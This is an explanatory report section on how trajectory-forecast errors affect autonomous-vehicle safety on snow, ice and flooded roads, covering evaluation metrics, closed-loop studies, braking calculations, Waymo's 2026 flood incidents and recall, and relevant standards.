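Whether a constant-velocity forecast would be more accurate than a dry-road forecast also depends on how each car behaves. For a car that brakes on ice from 50 km/h, a constant-velocity forecast overshoots by less than 5 metres after three seconds, while a dry-road forecast of a hard stop falls about 25 metres short. But for the 99 cautious drivers on the snowy street in the earlier example, the dry-road forecast was 4.8 metres too long, and a constant-velocity forecast would be 10.8 metres too long.

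A hard switch is therefore risky. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls deciding when and how to switch or combine predictors a central challenge. It describes an alternative to a hard switch, in which a rule-based planner and a learned predictor both contribute evidence for each possible manoeuvre. The learned predictor contributes little in unfamiliar scenes, so the rules have more influence. On the snowy street, a planner could keep both the early stop and the constant-velocity path as possible futures and leave enough room for either.

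## When does a worse prediction become a danger on the road?

A prediction error becomes dangerous when it changes the path or speed the planner chooses and the vehicle then lacks the time or grip to recover. Average displacement error measures neither condition, because it gives a car about to cross the vehicle's path the same weight as one that has already passed.

The same displacement error can cause a collision or be harmless, depending on where the other car is and which way the forecast is wrong. Suppose an autonomous vehicle meets an oncoming car on a street with lanes 3.5 metres wide. Both are 1.8 metres wide, so if they drive in the middle of their lanes, as forecast, they pass with 1.7 metres between them. If a snowbank makes the oncoming car drive 2 metres closer to the vehicle than forecast, their paths overlap by 0.3 metres and they collide. If a car behind the vehicle is 2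 metres further back than forecast, the displacement error is also 2 metres, but it causes no collision.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A planning-aware metric gives more weight to errors that would change the vehicle's plan. One way to build such a metric is to run the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the true paths, and compare the plans. In *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) argue against this because the score then depends on the particular planner, and a better planner might have coped with the same error.

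They use a planning cost instead, which is a number that is low for good plans and high for bad ones. Their method learns the cost from recorded driving, on the assumption that the recorded drivers chose well at least compared with similar alternatives. It then calculates how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the forecast position of each road user. If $g_a$ is this sensitivity for road user $a$ and $g_a^{\text{true}}$ the sensitivity at the true path, one version of the metric for $N$ road users is

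$$\text{piADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a \left[1 + \max(0,\; g_a - g_a^{\text{true}})\right] \text{ADE}_a$$

Ivanovic and Pavone demonstrate it with a simulated vehicle that meets another head-on. Two forecasts have the same ADE of 0.075, but one has the other vehicle veering into the first vehicle's path and the other has it steering away. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. The weights are therefore 1.33 and 1, which makes the error of the first forecast a third larger. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is how much smaller the second error is than the first.)

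This version of the metric gives extra weight to false alarms but not to missed dangers. Suppose the other vehicle veers into the path, with a sensitivity of 0.90, but the forecast has it steering away, with a sensitivity of 0.21. Subtracting the actual sensitivity from the forecast one gives −0.69, so the weight stays at 1. Using the absolute difference would raise the weight to 1.69. Forecasting that a car will stop at its line when it slides across is the same kind of error.

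A later paper, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), extends the approach to errors in estimating a road user's current position, which snow can also cause.

### Do larger forecast errors lead to worse driving?

SafeShift and ControlledShifts calculate collision rates by comparing forecasts with recorded paths. Several closed-loop studies instead let a planner act on the forecasts and measured how well forecast error predicts driving quality.

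In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran one planner with three learned predictors in 9,059 scenes from nuScenes. They scored the driving by collisions, comfort and travel time. Scenes with smaller prediction errors tended to have somewhat worse driving scores (the correlation between accuracy and driving score was −0.34 to −0.40). The correlation between accuracy and collisions was close to zero.

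These figures show that a scene's average error is almost useless for predicting whether the vehicle will collide in it. They compare scenes rather than predictors, so they do not mean that a less accurate predictor leads to better driving. Speed could explain part of the result, since fast traffic produces larger errors in metres and also shortens the journey.

Da and colleagues propose a score that depends on the scene. A separate network estimates the probability that a scene is critical, as a busy junction might be. In critical scenes, forecasts score well mostly by covering a wide area, and in simple scenes mostly by being accurate. The score's correlation with driving performance was positive but weak, at 0.18 to 0.27. A predictor could also raise its score by scattering its predicted paths. Da and colleagues suggest counting only the area that a road user can physically reach, which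 would depend on the friction coefficient.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight predictors, from a constant-velocity rule to HiVT, with two planners in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the vehicle. Average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed set of recordings had no significant relation to driving performance, but ADE measured during the simulated drives was strongly related to it with both planners. Each predictor makes the vehicle drive differently, which changes how others respond and therefore which situations the predictor has to forecast. Tran and colleagues attribute 70 to 77% of the mismatch between accuracy on recordings and driving performance to this effect. Measuring error only for road users that could affect the vehicle's plan explained much less of the mismatch.

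Computing time also affected driving performance. When the planner had to work in real time, it scored 0.753 for driving with the constant-velocity rule and 0.616 with HiVT. When it had 30 times as long for each decision, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. A condition-aware predictor that processes extra camera images must therefore improve the forecast enough to make up for any delay.

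Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, chose 50 scenes in which the vehicle and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. They tested each predictor with two planners. One uses only the most probable path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate response to each of several possible paths and delays the choice between them. The table gives the error during the drives and the share of scenes in which the vehicle was at fault in a collision.

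| Predictor | minADE (m) | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future paths | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 | 14% | 4% |
| Simple motion rules | 2.93 (one path), 1.52 (six paths) | 18% | 4% |

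Across the six learned predictors, the average collision rate was 13% with the single-path planner and 5% with the contingency planner. The choice of planner therefore mattered more than the choice of predictor. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in 12% of scenes. With 50 scenes, each collision changes the rate by 2 percentage points, so the differences between predictors could easily be due to chance. The recorded traffic also did not react to the vehicle, so real drivers might have avoided some of the collisions.

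For slippery roads, the result supports using a planner that accounts for unlikely paths. If a predictor assigns a 20% probability to a slide, a contingency planner can keep a response ready, whereas a single-path planner ignores the possibility.

With the contingency planner, driving scores held up until the average error in a scene reached about 1.3 metres. MTR's error was 0.60 metres on familiar data, 0.64 on the unfamiliar nuPlan recordings and 0.94 in the interactive scenes. If an unseen condition raised the error in interactive scenes by 20 to 31%, as the change of city and weather in Shifts did for other predictors, it would reach 1.13 to 1.23 metres, just below the limit.

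That calculation understates the danger on winter roads because the simulated vehicle follows a simple motion model in which tyres never slip. It can brake and steer around an unexpected hazard it detects late, when a real vehicle on snow could not.

Tran and colleagues tested predictors of very different quality and found a clear relation between prediction error during the drive and performance, while Bouzidi and colleagues found little difference among similar modern predictors. Both results make sense if only large differences in error matter. Bouzidi and colleagues also link forecasts that jump from one moment to the next to jerky driving with the single-path planner, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation. Snow-damaged tracks could cause such jumps, but neither study tested such tracks.

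A closed-loop score can also reward the wrong behaviour in bad weather. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores of eight planners on two benchmarks. Progress along the route predicted the closed-loop score better than collision avoidance did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45, respectively), partly because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving. Slow driving is often correct on snow, so a tester would have to change that penalty before using the benchmark for snowy conditions.

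### How low grip shortens the warning

A vehicle takes longer to stop on a slippery road, so it needs an earlier warning. A predictor trained on dry roads may give the warning no earlier than usual.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle and another car approach a junction at 50 km/h on different roads. The other car must give way, but its driver has not noticed the junction and is not braking. The two paths cross 5 metres beyond the other car's stop line, and both cars would reach that point at the same time. The predictor warns the planner once the other car can no longer stop at its line, and the autonomous vehicle starts to brake 0.3 seconds later.

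By the braking formula, the other car needs 12.3 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 32.8 metres on snow with a coefficient of 0.3. If the predictor assumes a dry road when there is snow, its warning comes 20.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, too late.

| Road | Friction assumed for the other car | Vehicle's distance to the crossing point at the warning | Distance it needs to stop | Result |
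|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 17.3 m | 16.5 m | Stops 0.8 m before the crossing point |
| Snow | 0.3 | 37.8 m | 36.9 m | Stops 0.8 m before the crossing point |
| Snow | 0.8 | 17.3 m | 36.9 m | Reaches the crossing point at 39 km/h |

With the correct friction value, the earlier warning exactly offsets the longer braking distance, because the same snow affects both cars. With the wrong value, the warning comes as late as it would on a dry road, but the vehicle still needs the longer distance to brake on snow. It could stop within the remaining 17.3 metres only if it were travelling at 33 km/h or less when the warning came.

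This is close to a worst case, because most drivers brake long before the last possible moment, so a learned predictor can often predict that a car may not stop from the fact that it hasn't braked yet. But the predictor learned on dry roads when to treat a lack of braking as a warning sign, and on snow it should do so earlier.

Low grip can also make a vehicle leave its lane when there is no other traffic. *VLM-CASE* (2026) compares lane-following controllers on dry, wet and snowy surfaces. All the controllers completed every run on the dry and wet surfaces. On snow, those whose limits did not adapt to the surface completed 6 of 18 runs and left the lane in the rest, while the adaptive controller completed all 18. These failures were due to low grip in bends, not to the vehicle's forecasts.

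A low average error can also hide a failure. On snow, the controllers that kept leaving the lane had a mean sideways error of about 0.05 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the one that never left it. A failed run ended as soon as the vehicle left the lane, so its average covered mostly the easy driving before that.

### The 2026 floods

The best-documented failures of driverless cars on a bad road surface in 2026 involved floodwater. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost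 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the April 20 incident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the filing, the defect is that a vehicle on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The filing's cause field is blank, so the public record does not explain why the vehicle drove on. In a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company called the problem "an area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads.

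Waymo first restricted where and when its vehicles could drive by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps to keep the vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), states that all affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April and that Waymo was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA asked Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

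The interim limits did not keep every vehicle out of the water. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that on 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Videos from the same storms showed a stalled Waymo car with water almost up to its headlights. The company paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, and soon resumed it in some of those cities.

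On 18 November 2026, several robotaxis in San Francisco stopped at flooded places and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one in the middle of a flooded crosswalk that other drivers had to go around. The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), says Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but a vehicle that stops in a junction obstructs other traffic.

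In these incidents, the cars misjudged the road ahead rather than the movements of other road users, so a better motion predictor would not have kept the San Antonio car out of the creek. Better detection alone would not have been enough either, because the car detected the flood but responded wrongly. The incidents show how misjudging the road surface can lead a driverless car into danger on a public road, but they provide no evidence about how well such cars predict traffic in rain or snow.

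### Has a misjudged car on ice caused a crash?

No public account from before December 2026 appears to attribute a collision on snow or ice to an autonomous vehicle misjudging another vehicle's motion. This is weak evidence of safety, because driverless cars have driven little in such conditions. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) reported tens of thousands of miles of experience in snow and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. The snow mileage equals less than 0.1% of the fully autonomous total, and a human may have been at the wheel for some of it.

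Most of the crash record comes from warmer places. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries. Experts interviewed for the article caution that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Los Angeles streets almost never have snow.

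Even a crash on ice might not reveal a forecasting error, because the federal crash-report form has fields for the weather and the road surface but none for what the vehicle had predicted. In 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, the Waymo car was standing still. If a car slid on ice into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the crash would look much like those in the statistics, although an earlier forecast of the slide might have given the robotaxi time to move. An investigator would need the vehicle's stored forecasts to determine whether a forecasting error contributed to the crash.

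### Keeping vehicles out of bad weather

Operators limit the danger mainly by keeping vehicles within the operational design domain, the set of places, weather and other circumstances in which a driving system is designed to operate. If the domain excludes heavy snow, the predictor does not need to work in it, provided that the vehicle is off the road before heavy snow starts.

AccuWeather reports that Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and current conditions, and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. Waymo took a smaller step before the November storm by reducing its San Francisco fleet, which left fewer cars that could get stuck. The interim recall remedy also limited exposure by excluding certain roads at risky times, and it did not require the vehicle to judge the depth of the water.

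These limits cover whole cities or roads for hours at a time, but grip can change within a few metres. A weather forecast may justify a pause before a snowstorm, but not before a clear night when water from a leaking pipe freezes across one street. Weather can also change during a trip, so the vehicle must still drive well enough in the excluded condition to reach a safe place to stop.

Waymo tests in stages before it adds winter weather to its operating domain. Its October 2025 article describes real driving in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, tests on closed courses where vehicles lose traction on ice, and simulation of rare events. Waymo states that its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that it reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also shares its measurements with Waymo's other cars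 in the same city.

The article gives no error rates for any of this. It says the system draws conclusions from how other road users behave, but not whether the predictor accounts for other cars needing more room to stop on ice. A system could slow its own vehicle correctly on snow and still predict that a car on the crossing road will stop as it would on dry pavement.

The tests continued through the following winter. In March 2026, Waymo released footage of its cars on slushy streets in six locations, as Hunt (2026) reported in PhillyVoice. In Philadelphia, the company began with manual driving in summer 2025 and moved in December to autonomous driving with a person behind the wheel, but it had not yet deployed cars there without one. Its remaining winter work included choosing pickup points when ploughed snow blocks the kerb and learning how each city clears its roads. Later in the year,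 it chose Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix for the first rollout of the Ojai, a new robotaxi better equipped for snowy roads.

Staged testing reduces the risk but slows the collection of evidence. If the cars stay off the road on the worst days, those days remain rare in the recordings used to train the predictor. Human drivers can record those days instead, but other road users may react differently to a driverless car.

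### What do standards and rules require?

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the system is broken. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, including weather, that expose a design weakness, and they reduce the risk from both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. A typical case is a predictor that works as designed on dry roads but fails on ice.

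IEEE 2846, also from 2022, covers the assumptions in safety models about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It lists the kinds of assumptions developers should consider but does not set their numerical values. No single friction value would be a cautious assumption for both a car ahead and a crossing car.

US federal rules on automated driving mostly address problems after they occur. Companies must report certain crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects, but their driving systems do not have to pass a winter test before going on sale. NHTSA's letter to Waymo also requires eight quarterly progress reports on the flood recall, followed by three annual ones. Some states require more in advance. California's 2018 deployment rules made manufacturers name the common conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which their vehicles could not drive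 reliably.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to adapt its speed to the surroundings, including bad weather. It also sets a limit for cars that cut in. As adopted, it requires the system to avoid a slower car that moves into its lane if the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.2 seconds. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², which takes a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, more than the typical wet road in the earlier table offers. On snow with a coefficient of 0.3, the vehicle would need about 2 seconds.
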